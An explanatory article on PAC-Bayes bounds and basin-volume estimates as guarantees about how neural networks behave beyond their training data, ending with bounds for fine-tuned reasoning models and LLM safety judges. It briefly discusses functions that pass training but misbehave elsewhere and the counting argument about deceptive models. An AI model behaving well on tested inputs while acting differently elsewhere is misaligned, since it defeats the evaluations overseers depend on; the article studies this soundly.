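# Basin volume and PAC-Bayes bounds as guarantees about neural network behaviour

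## Why weigh a network's possible solutions instead of listing them?

PAC-Bayes bounds and basin-volume estimates are mathematical tools for reasoning about how a neural network will behave on inputs outside its training data. Both start from the fact that training picks one network out of an enormous number that would have fitted the training data equally well but can differ on any other input. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") limits the average error of a whole collection of networks on new data. A basin-volume estimate measures how much room a trained network and its near-equivalents take up among all the settings the network could have had. Both tools give weights to whole sets of networks instead of examining each network separately, much as a probability gives weights to sets of outcomes. A rule that assigns weights this way is called a measure.

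Basin volume and PAC-Bayes bounds interest people who work on AI safety because a model can pass every test its developers think of and still do harm in a situation nobody tried.

### Weights, loss and functions

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, loosely called weights, which sit in layers of units. In one common design, each hidden unit (a unit between input and output) adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total t if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule, max(0, t), is called ReLU, for "rectified linear unit".

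Training starts from random weights, usually drawn from a bell curve or a uniform distribution. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples, with zero as a perfect score. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of examples, calculates which way each weight should move to lower the loss on that batch, shifts all the weights a little, and repeats with the next batch. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that SGD routinely gets every training label right, even in networks with many more weights than training examples.

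SGD changes a network's weights, but people who use the network care about its outputs. The parameter-function map connects the two. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines it as the rule that takes a setting of the weights to the input-output function the network then computes. Many settings give the same function, which is the first problem with listing solutions.

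### A list of weight settings

A network with one input x, one hidden ReLU unit and one output can compute 3 · ReLU(2x). Doubling the weight into the unit and halving the weight out of it gives 1.5 · ReLU(4x), which is the same function because ReLU(4x) is twice ReLU(2x) for every x. The same works for any positive factor, so every pair of positive weights whose product is 6 computes this function. These pairs form a continuous curve, so no list can include them all.

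Larger networks have the same freedom many times over. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by a positive factor α and its outgoing weights by 1/α leaves the output unchanged. Each hidden unit can have its own factor, so a layer of d units has d independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights also has no effect, which gives d! equivalent orderings of the layer (d! is d × (d − 1) × … × 1). Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that every sufficiently regular transformation of the whole weight space that preserves the function is a combination of these rescalings and swaps.

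A network's units can be ordered in too many ways to list. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^3,498 orderings for a plain network with three layers of 512 units and about 10^55,109 for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They give 10^82 as an upper estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Language models also have weights that can change continuously without changing the output. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) show this for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates the words of a text to one another. One of attention's weight matrices can be multiplied by any invertible matrix as long as a second one is multiplied by the inverse.

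Rescaling also makes ordinary volume, the most obvious measure of a set of solutions, unhelpful. In the one-unit network, consider all pairs of positive weights whose product lies between 5.9 and 6.1, so that the network behaves nearly the same for all of them. These pairs form an endless strip around the curve. The strip gets thinner as it extends, but its area is infinite. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, conclude more generally that the volumes of minima (regions of low loss) are infinite. Comparing two infinite volumes doesn't show which set is larger, which is one reason to measure with a probability distribution, whose total is always 1.

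Rescaled and reordered copies of a network behave identically, so listing functions instead of weights would count them only once. The list would still contain different functions that fit the training data equally well, because the data leave free some weights that affect behaviour on other inputs. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, mention a set of digit images in which several pixel positions are never used. If a pixel is blank in every training image, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the training outputs, but they can change the output for an image in which the pixel is lit. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) deliberately uses the same freedom, adding arbitrary changes to the input weights along directions that the data never occupy.

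### A list of functions

If the possible inputs and outputs are finite in number, so are the functions, and a list is at least conceivable. Four-digit addition shows how long it would be. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small transformer on this task, in one experiment with 992 training problems and more than 600 repetitions from different random starts. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, did the counting. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function, for this purpose, is any table that assigns one of the 19,999 sums to each of the 10^8 pairs. The training problems fix 992 entries of the table and leave the other 99,999,008 open, so the number of consistent functions is

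19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

Writing down one of these tables takes about 179 megabytes. There were about 1.10 × 10^430,100,828 possible tables before training, and the 992 problems removed about 4,267 of that number's 430 million digits.

Only one of the consistent functions is addition. Most of the others look nothing like addition, but some are very close to it. One adds correctly except when both numbers are 9,900 or above, when it answers zero. It is wrong on one pair in 10,000, so a random draw of 992 problems has about a 90% chance of containing no such pair. If wrong answers on large numbers did damage, this function would be misaligned in the sense that matters here, because it is right on the training data but does something unwanted elsewhere.

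Belrose and Pope's figure includes tables that a network cannot compute, though. The transformer in the experiment had a single block and, going by its published dimensions, roughly 200,000 weights. At 32 bits each, these weights have about 10^1,900,000 possible settings, so the network can compute at most that many functions. That is a tiny fraction of Belrose and Pope's figure, but still far too many for anyone to read through.

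Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, so a complete table of answers fits in 16 bytes, but there are 2^128 possible tables, each a different function. They checked that the network can express almost all of these functions. Mingard and colleagues trained similar networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, which leaves 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, functions that fit the training data. A computer checking a billion functions a second would take almost 600 years to check them all.

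Networks that fit their training data but fail on new data can be found in practice. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks scored almost perfectly on the training data but did about as well as random guessing on a fresh test set. Their weights were close to those of networks that ordinary SGD finds.

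### Weights in place of a list

A neural network's possible solutions are too numerous to list, and treating them all as equally likely gives the wrong answer. Mingard and colleagues simulated a learner that picks at random, with equal chances, among all the functions that fit the 64 training inputs. It did no better than guessing on the other 64. Networks trained with SGD did much better when the target function was simple, and the transformers in the addition experiment learned to add. (Belrose and Pope made their count to argue against a similar inference in AI safety, that deceptive models are likely because there are so many of them.) Some functions must therefore count for much more than others, and probabilities can express how much.

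Suppose a network could compute only four functions, A, B, C and D, and random initial weights produced them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 3/16 and 1/16. These probabilities form the prior, a distribution fixed before anyone looks at the training data. The prior volume of a function or a set of functions is its total probability under the prior, so D has prior volume 1/16, and C and D together have 1/4.

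Suppose the training data contradict A and B. The Bayesian posterior drops them and rescales the prior probabilities of C and D to add to 1, which gives C 3/4 and D 1/4. If C is the function the designers want and D is misaligned, a network drawn from this posterior is misaligned with probability 1/4. Counting C and D equally would give 1/2.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior Q has moved from the prior P:

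KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(f) · log(Q(f) / P(f)),

with the sum running over all functions f. In the example both survivors have become four times as probable as before, so the divergence is log 4, which is 2 bits, or about 1.39 nats if one uses natural logarithms. That is no coincidence. Whenever the data merely strike out functions and leave the rest in proportion, the divergence equals the logarithm of 1 over the prior volume of the consistent functions, here 1/4. It becomes infinite if Q gives any probability to a function that P ruled out from the start.

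Real priors are far more lopsided than this one. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled random weights for their seven-input network up to 10^10 times and counted how often the network computed each function. The frequent functions were all simple, and a curve fitted to the counts implies that prior volumes span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because a sample of 10^10 is too small to measure the frequency of functions rarer than about one in 10^10. But the observed counts are uneven enough to rule out weighting all functions equally.

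Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that random initial weights would land in the region around the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model, where its behaviour stays almost the same. They required the KL divergence between the outputs of the trained network and those of the network with changed weights to be below 0.01 nats. The estimated probability was about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The method is much more likely to underestimate such a probability than to overestimate it, but no plausible correction would make it large. The important comparison is between this probability and the volume of the alternatives.

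### What a guarantee has to fix

With these terms, we can state the kind of guarantee this approach aims for: *a network drawn this way misbehaves with probability at most ε*, where ε is some small number. Such a guarantee is attractive because it covers all the candidates at once, including those nobody has thought of. But it has no definite meaning until we settle four questions, which the following sections cover.

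"Drawn this way" refers to a distribution over networks, and ε is defined only relative to that distribution. The four-function example used the posterior that follows from random initial weights. With a different prior, D might have had a prior volume of 1/1,000 or 1/2.

The definition of "misbehaves" must specify a distribution over inputs. The function that fails when both numbers are 9,900 or above has an error rate of one in 10,000 if users pick their pairs uniformly at random. With the same training data, the same function could fail 100 percent of the time for an accountant who only adds large numbers.

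Failure also needs a definition, because a harmful plan or a misleading answer can be harder to recognise than a wrong sum. The definition must also say whether ε is a share of networks or a share of answers. An average error of 1 percent could mean that one network in a hundred gets everything wrong and the rest are flawless, or that every network gets one input in a hundred wrong. The difference matters to someone deploying a single network, because in the first case it could be the one that always fails.

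In practice, people train networks with SGD or a related method rather than by sampling from a posterior. To apply their bound to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume, informally, that SGD samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of this idea, that training samples exactly from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks, though they endorse weaker versions. If SGD favours some of the solutions that fit the training data for reasons unrelated to volume, a bound on the posterior can be correct without guaranteeing how the trained network will behave.

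## How does a PAC-Bayes bound work?

A PAC-Bayes bound uses the errors that a collection of networks makes on its training data to put an upper limit on the errors it will make on new data. The limit applies whatever method produced the networks, so it holds whether or not SGD samples from a posterior. The derivation begins with a much simpler fact about a single network chosen in advance.

### One hypothesis

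Suppose that n training examples come independently from some fixed distribution. Let h be a hypothesis, the theory's word for one candidate function. Its true error R(h) is the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same distribution wrong, and its training error r(h) is the share of the n examples it gets wrong. If somebody picked h before seeing the examples, each example is like a flip of a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability R(h). The observed share r(h) is then unlikely to be far below R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, puts a number on this:

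Pr[R(h) > r(h) + s] ≤ exp(−2ns²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for s gives the form that Alquier (2024) proves in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the square root is about 0.0062, so the true error is at most 0.62 percentage points above the observed one.

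Training uses the examples to pick h, which breaks the assumption that h was chosen before the examples. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of landing heads ten times in a row. If 1,024 people each flip a fair coin ten times, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets ten heads, and choosing that person's coin afterwards doesn't make it biased. Similarly, a large enough set of bad networks will include some that fit the training data by luck, and training selects for networks that fit.

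### Sharing out the failure probability

To cover a network picked afterwards, the inequality has to hold for all the candidates at once. The probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. So if the hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can divide the total allowance δ among them. Hypothesis h gets the share δP(h), where the numbers P(h) add up to at most 1. Putting δP(h) in place of δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h at once,

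R(h) ≤ r(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) calls this the Occam's razor bound, and *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Seldin, 2025) calls it "the little brother of PAC-Bayes". P is the prior, and ln(1/P(h)) is the penalty for picking h after seeing the data. In the earlier four-function example, the penalty would be 0.69 nats for A, which had a prior probability of 1/2, and 2.77 nats for D, which had a prior probability of 1/16.

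Langford shows how using training data widens the error range, with the example of a weather forecaster that always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If these are fresh test days, its true error lies between 26% and 50% with 90% confidence. If they are training days, and the prior gave this forecaster a probability of 0.1 beforehand, the range widens to between 22% and 54%.

The bound is named after a particular way of choosing P. Hypotheses are described in a fixed language in which each description makes clear where it ends, and a hypothesis with a description of L bits gets prior probability 2^−L. These probabilities add up to at most 1. Each bit adds ln 2, or 0.693 nats, to ln(1/P), so hypotheses with short descriptions get tighter limits.

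A uniform prior over every possible setting of a network's weights works badly. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), the earlier version of Alquier's tutorial, considers a small image classifier with 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units whose weights can only be +1 or −1. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks, so under a uniform prior the complexity term for each is about 693,000 nats. With 10,000 training examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the formula limits the true error to 5.9, or 590%. (The tutorial prints 13.58, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) A million examples would lower the limit to 59%, which is still worse than guessing between the two labels at random.

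A better proof cannot, in general, reduce the bound's penalty for low prior probability, because Langford constructs, for any prior, a learning problem on which the bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², which is almost the full δ that the bound allows. However, the hypotheses in his construction make their errors independently. Two networks that differ by a tiny change in one weight nearly always succeed or fail together, so counting them separately makes the penalty larger than it needs to be. If the weights vary continuously, a Gaussian prior gives any exact setting a probability of zero, which makes the penalty infinite. Rounding the weights makes the penalty finite but still large. At 32 bits per weight, it is 4.4 million nats for a network with 200,000 weights.

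### Paying for a distribution

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this waste by applying the complexity penalty to a distribution Q over hypotheses instead of to a single hypothesis. Alquier traces them to work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson in 1997 and by David McAllester in 1998. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), McAllester wanted to combine the informative priors of Bayesian statistics with guarantees that hold whatever distribution the examples come from. The general square-root bound now named after him comes from *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999).

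The main step in the derivation is the change-of-measure inequality. For any quantity g(h) that depends on the hypothesis,

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(g)],

where E_Q is an average over hypotheses drawn from Q and E_P is an average over hypotheses drawn from P. To prove it, rewrite the average of exp(g) under P as an average under Q, multiplying each term by P(h)/Q(h). That is the same as subtracting ln(Q(h)/P(h)) from g(h) in the exponent. The average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, and the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) under Q is KL(Q‖P). Taking logarithms gives the inequality. It is useful because Q can depend on the training data in complicated ways, while P doesn't depend on them at all.

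Now let g(h) = β(R(h) − r(h)), where β is a positive number chosen in advance. The rest of the argument, as *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* presents it, has three steps:

1. For each fixed h, average exp(g(h)) over all the training samples that could have been drawn. Hoeffding's work shows that this average is at most exp(β²/8n).
2. Average over h drawn from P as well. The limit stays the same, because P is the same for every sample and the two averages can be taken in either order.
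3. Apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample we actually got has E_P[exp(g)] ≤ exp(β²/8n)/δ.

Substituting this into the change-of-measure inequality and dividing by β gives

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / β + β/8n

for every Q at once. This version is due to the statistician Olivier Catoni. The Q that makes its right-hand side smallest is the Gibbs posterior, which reweights the prior by exp(−βr(h)).

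If Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis h, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), the same term as in the Occam bound. Spreading the probability over several hypotheses can make the KL lower. In the four-function example, it is 1.67 nats for C alone and 2.77 for D alone, but only 1.39 for the posterior that gives C probability 3/4 and D 1/4. When a network's weights are continuous, the KL is infinite if Q puts all its probability on a single setting of the weights, but it can be finite if Q is spread over a region.

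Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, first used this on neural networks in 2001. They trained networks with two hidden units on 100 or 200 examples. Then they searched, one weight at a time, for the amount of bell-curve noise that would lower the training accuracy by a set amount. Their Q was the trained network with noise of roughly these sizes added afresh at every use, and their prior was a bell curve centred on zero. For a weight with trained value m, noise of standard deviation s and a prior of standard deviation σ, the price in nats is

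½ · (m²/σ² + s²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²)).

With σ = 1 and m = 0.5, a weight that tolerates noise of only s = 0.1 adds 1.93 nats to the KL divergence, while one that tolerates s = 1 adds 0.125. A network can therefore have many weights and a modest total divergence if most of the weights have little effect on its output. Langford and Caruana's bounds were two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best earlier ones for such networks. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) later extended the approach to networks with millions of weights.

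### The square-root form and the kl form

Catoni's version has an awkward feature. The best β depends on KL(Q‖P), which nobody knows until after training, but β has to be chosen before. McAllester's form has no β and pays for this with an extra logarithm. With the constants that Alquier (2025) gives in *PAC-Bayes bounds*, it reads

E_Q[R] ≤ E_Q[r] + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n).

A tighter form measures the gap between training error and true error differently. Write kl(q‖p), with small letters, for the KL divergence between two coins that land on "wrong" with probabilities q and p:

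kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The kl form of the bound is then

kl(E_Q[r] ‖ E_Q[R]) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

To use this inequality, one puts in the training error and finds the largest true error that satisfies it, normally with a computer. Matthias Seeger and John Langford proved an early version, and Maurer reduced the extra logarithm to its present size in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2013, first circulated in 2004). The proof uses the same ingredients as before, with n · kl(r(h)‖R(h)) as g(h). Maurer showed that the average of exp(g(h)) over training samples is at most 2√n when n is at least 8, which gives the 2√n in both formulas.

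Suppose a network has a description of 1,000 bits, in a language that someone fixed before seeing the data, and makes no errors on 60,000 training examples. Let δ = 0.01. Q puts all its weight on this network, so KL(Q‖P) = 1,000 · ln 2 = 693.1 nats. The extra logarithm is ln(2 · 244.9/0.01) = 10.8, which makes 703.9 in total. When the training error is zero, kl(0‖p) is simply −ln(1 − p), and the kl form becomes

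−ln(1 − R) ≤ 703.9/60,000 = 0.01173, so R ≤ 1.17%.

The square-root form gives √(703.9/120,000) = 0.0766, or 7.66%. McAllester's original constants were slightly larger and would give 7.8%.

A direct count confirms the smaller figure. A network with a true error of 1.156% classifies 60,000 independent examples correctly with probability (1 − 0.01156)^60,000, or about 10^−303. There are 2^1,000, or about 10^301, strings of 1,000 bits. So the probability that at least one network with a 1,000-bit description and a true error above 1.156% classifies every example correctly is at most about 1 in 100, which is δ. The kl form is only about 0.01 percentage points looser than this count.

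Why is the square-root form so much worse here? Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much random variation as a fair coin shows, but a network that is nearly always right varies far less. As Dziugaite and Roy point out, when the training error is near zero and c stands for the right-hand side of the kl form, that form gives a limit of about c while the square-root form gives one proportional to √c. A fourfold increase in the number of examples cuts the first to about a quarter and the second only to a half. The advantage shrinks as training errors become more common. With the same price, the same n and the same δ, the two forms give these limits on the true error:

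| Training error | kl form | Square-root form |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| 30% | 37.3% | 37.7% |

Requiring more confidence barely loosens the bound. Lowering δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds only 9.2 nats and raises the kl limit from 1.17% to 1.18%. Almost all of the 703.9 nats come from the description of the network.

### What exactly is guaranteed

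The failure probability δ refers to the draw of the training data. If many people each drew their own 60,000 examples and followed the same procedure with the same prior, the bound would be wrong for at most about one in a hundred of them. This doesn't mean that this particular network has a 99% chance of a true error below 1.2%. That claim would require a prior one can believe, which a PAC-Bayes bound does not need.

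When Q covers many networks, the bound limits their average error, and some of them can be much worse than that average. Langford and Caruana's bound applies only to the noisy version of their network, and the trained network at the centre of the noise might be better or worse than the average. A majority vote weighted by Q has an error of at most twice the bound, because the vote can be wrong only on inputs where networks holding at least half of Q's probability are wrong.

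Some PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a single network h drawn from Q. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* gives one that replaces KL(Q‖P) with ln(Q(h)/P(h)), using densities if the weights are continuous. This bound fails with probability at most δ over the random draws of both the data and the network. It suits someone who will deploy only one network, although it still bounds an average over inputs.

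The loss has to be bounded. It can be 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct answer, or any score between 0 and 1. If someone could score how harmful each answer is on that scale, the same theorem would limit average harm on new inputs. With an unbounded loss, a very rare input could have an enormous loss and be missing from the sample, so the proofs need some other assumption about how large losses can get.

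A PAC-Bayes bound requires the training examples to be independent of one another and the new inputs to come from the same distribution as those examples. For example, a bound calculated for uniformly random pairs of numbers gives no direct guarantee to an accountant who only adds large numbers. Langford calls independence the only assumption in his setting that nobody can verify, and notes that even his weather example violates it slightly, because neighbouring days have similar weather.

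### Good, bad and learned priors

The prior P must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. Otherwise, anyone could train a network and then choose a prior concentrated on it, which would remove the penalty for differing from the prior. The bound on the error would then be low even for a network that had memorised random labels. The second step of the proof would fail, because P would change from sample to sample and the averages could no longer be swapped.

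Unlike P, Q can depend on the data in any way, and it needn't be a Bayesian posterior. This is why the bound can apply to networks trained with SGD, as long as someone can build a suitable Q around them and calculate its divergence from P.

A prior can be badly wrong without making the bound false. The union bound and Markov's inequality hold for any P, and a poor choice only gives too small a share of the failure probability to the hypotheses that turn out to fit. Suppose the network in the example had needed 10,000 bits in a less efficient language. The kl limit would have been 10.9% instead of 1.17%, and at 100,000 bits it would have been 69%. All three limits are valid for the same network. If the prior gives the network no probability at all, the complexity term is infinite and the limit is an error rate of 100%, which is true but useless. By contrast, the Bayesian posterior probability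 of 1/4 for the misaligned function in the four-function example was only as trustworthy as the prior.

One can try several priors and report the best result if the bound accounts for the choice. Langford and Caruana, and later Dziugaite and Roy, wanted to choose the width of their bell-curve prior after training. They listed the possible widths in advance and divided δ among them, giving the j-th width a share of 6/(π²j²), so that the shares add up to 1. Using the hundredth width on the list adds 9.7 nats to the bound's complexity term, which is negligible compared with the total for most networks.

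A prior can also be learned from data if the bound is calculated on different data. Seeger suggested splitting the sample in two, using the first part to construct P and the second to calculate the bound. P doesn't depend on the second part, so it counts as fixed in advance. Suppose that 30,000 of the 60,000 examples produce a prior for which KL(Q‖P) is only 50 nats for a good Q, and that the networks in Q make no errors on the other 30,000. The kl limit on the error rate is then 0.20%, even with only half the examples counted. Splitting helps when the reduction in KL divergence outweighs the loss of examples. Dziugaite and Roy later proved that a prior may even use the same examples as the bound if replacing any one example would barely change the prior, though this adds some terms to the bound. Seldin's recursive method updates the prior several times in sequence.

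If the first part of the data is used to choose one network and the prior puts all its weight there, splitting the data amounts to an ordinary test on the remaining examples. The bound's penalty for departing from the prior is then zero, leaving only the penalty for the chosen confidence level. Langford's test-set bound calculates this case directly. For a network that makes no errors on 10,000 fresh examples, it limits the true error to 0.046% at δ = 0.01, far below the 1.17% calculated for the 1,000-bit network from 60,000 training examples. Langford still argues for calculating bounds from training data because the network can't learn from examples held back for testing, which can be a severe loss when examples are scarce.

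## How tight are the bounds for real networks?

The tightest PAC-Bayes bounds for language models are now within a few percentage points of the models' test error. Researchers get these bounds by compressing the models or restricting what training can change, so the bounds often apply to a different network from the one people would prefer to use. Testing a model on fresh examples usually gives a tighter bound with less work.

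### Noisy networks

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy calculated what they believed were the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They trained networks on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Langford and Caruana had measured each weight's tolerance for noise separately. That method fails in a large network, where changing any one weight barely matters but changing thousands together can. Dziugaite and Roy instead gave every weight its own bell curve, starting from the weights that SGD had found. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centres and widths of all the curves at once to lower the bound.

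The resulting limits on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The limit computed from held-out images was about 3%. As with Langford and Caruana's networks, the PAC-Bayes figures apply only to the noisy versions of the networks.

Part of the looseness comes from the bell curves. If two weights have to change together to keep the output the same, independent noise on each of them can't follow that pattern, so the noise has to be small and the KL divergence is large. The Gibbs posterior has no such restriction, but it is hard to sample from. Ujváry and colleagues did this for MNIST networks in *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023), and found that the usual independent bell curves made the bounds looser by as much as 5 to 6 percentage points. That is a substantial loss, although smaller than the gap of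 13 to 19 points between Dziugaite and Roy's bounds and their held-out figure. (The networks differ, so the comparison is rough.)

Another part comes from measuring the divergence between distributions over weights, although only the functions those weights compute matter. The one-unit network 3 · ReLU(2x) from earlier has weights 2 and 3. With a prior of standard deviation 1 centred on zero, the distance between the centres of the bell curves contributes (2² + 3²)/2 = 6.5 nats to the KL divergence. Weights of 20 and 0.3 give the same function but contribute about 200 nats. The smallest possible contribution for this function is 6 nats, when both weights are √6.

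Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, developed an algorithm that rescales a whole ReLU network to minimise the KL divergence. It adjusts one hidden unit's factor at a time, and they proved that with the usual Gaussian prior it converges to the single best set of factors. They tested it on MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights and on a network with 5.2 million weights for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The KL divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half, as expected when the bound depends on the square root of the KL divergence.

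Some bounds dropped from above 100% to below it. But a bound that starts just above 100% and halves is still around 50%, well above the 2% to 4% of test images that the MNIST networks in this experiment misclassified. Rouchouse and colleagues also proved that a divergence that ignored rescaling would be at least as small as the one their algorithm finds, but they have no practical way to calculate it for real networks.

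### Compressed networks

If a network has a short description, the Occam's razor bound applies to that exact network, so no noise is needed. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) traces the use of this idea for deep networks to work by Wenda Zhou and colleagues in 2019. Zhou's group obtained an upper bound of 96.5% on the error of a compressed classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound was barely non-vacuous.

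Sanae Lotfi and colleagues tightened the method in 2022 and extended it to language models in 2024. They trained the weights only along a small number of random directions, which a computer can regenerate from a seed. The description then has to include only how far the weights moved in each direction, and rounding these distances makes it shorter still. For language models, they combined this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's large weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two much thinner matrices. Their language-model bounds cover how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

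### Reinforcement learning on a four-billion-parameter model

The newer bounds concern how well models do tasks. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied a common way of improving a language model's reasoning, in which the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. They trained separate versions of Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries.

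A language model chooses each token at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Its true accuracy is an average over all the answers it could write, and the chance of each answer depends on the model. The standard argument, however, needs randomness that doesn't depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues solved this problem with a known technique, the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible next token, the method draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and adds −ln(−ln U) to the model's score for that token. It then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the same probability as ordinary sampling. The random numbers can be drawn before anyone has chosen a model, so the answer becomes a fixed function of the problem, the random numbers and the model. The standard argument then works, with the problems and random numbers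 together treated as the data.

The fine-tuned model also needs a short description. Zhu and colleagues first trained a "teacher" with ordinary LoRA and no limit on description length. Then they trained a "student" to imitate it. The student generated answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. This training could change only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the model, or 3,984 in all, and afterwards they rounded each number to one of five values. The complete update took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte, and the students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the same 3,984 numbers by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, gave bounds about 15% worse on average.

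Because the bound concerns accuracy, it is a lower limit. Let C be the length of the update in bits, n the number of training problems, n₀ the number of them on which the researchers measured accuracy, and k the number of answers per problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true accuracy is no lower than the measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√k) · √((C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / 2n) + √(ln(3/δ) / 2n₀).

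The mathematics student had C = 7,726 and n = 456,285, with n₀ = 4,096, k = 64 and δ = 0.05. The first term is 8.6 percentage points and the second is 2.2, for a total of about 11. The database student's update was slightly longer, but with 2.5 million training problems its total is 6 points. Across the four domains, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

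The comparison with the original model is more informative because it shows that training did not merely memorise answers. The mathematics update has one bit for every 59 training problems, which is too little to store the solutions.

The billions of weights in Qwen3.5-4B add nothing to C, because the description covers only how the student differs from the original model. The original model is part of the fixed language in which the description is written. Leaving it out of C is legitimate if it doesn't depend on the examples used for the bound. That is hard to check for a model trained on web text, since its training data may include public collections of problems. A held-out test drawn from the same collections would have the same weakness. It is also unknown whether such a small update would be enough for a model a hundred times larger.

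### Safety judges

Companies increasingly use language models to judge whether another model's answers are safe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) calculated bounds on how often such judges are wrong. They fine-tuned five existing judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets of prompts and answers with existing safety labels.

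Lamb and colleagues used even smaller updates than Zhu and colleagues. In the most extreme version, training could change only one number in each of the model's layers, and they rounded each number to two bits. That makes 64 bits for a judge with 32 layers. Turning the rounded values back into weights also requires a scale. A separate scale for each layer would have added 512 bits, so they used one 16-bit scale for the whole model, for a total of 80 bits. This method, which they call LoRA-GT, gave the tightest bound for every combination of model, data and loss they tried, while ordinary LoRA gave a limit of 100% every time. The ordinary LoRA updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, the largest of the four collections.

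The table gives the ranges over the five judges. All limits hold with 95% confidence.

| Data | Examples | Limit on error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

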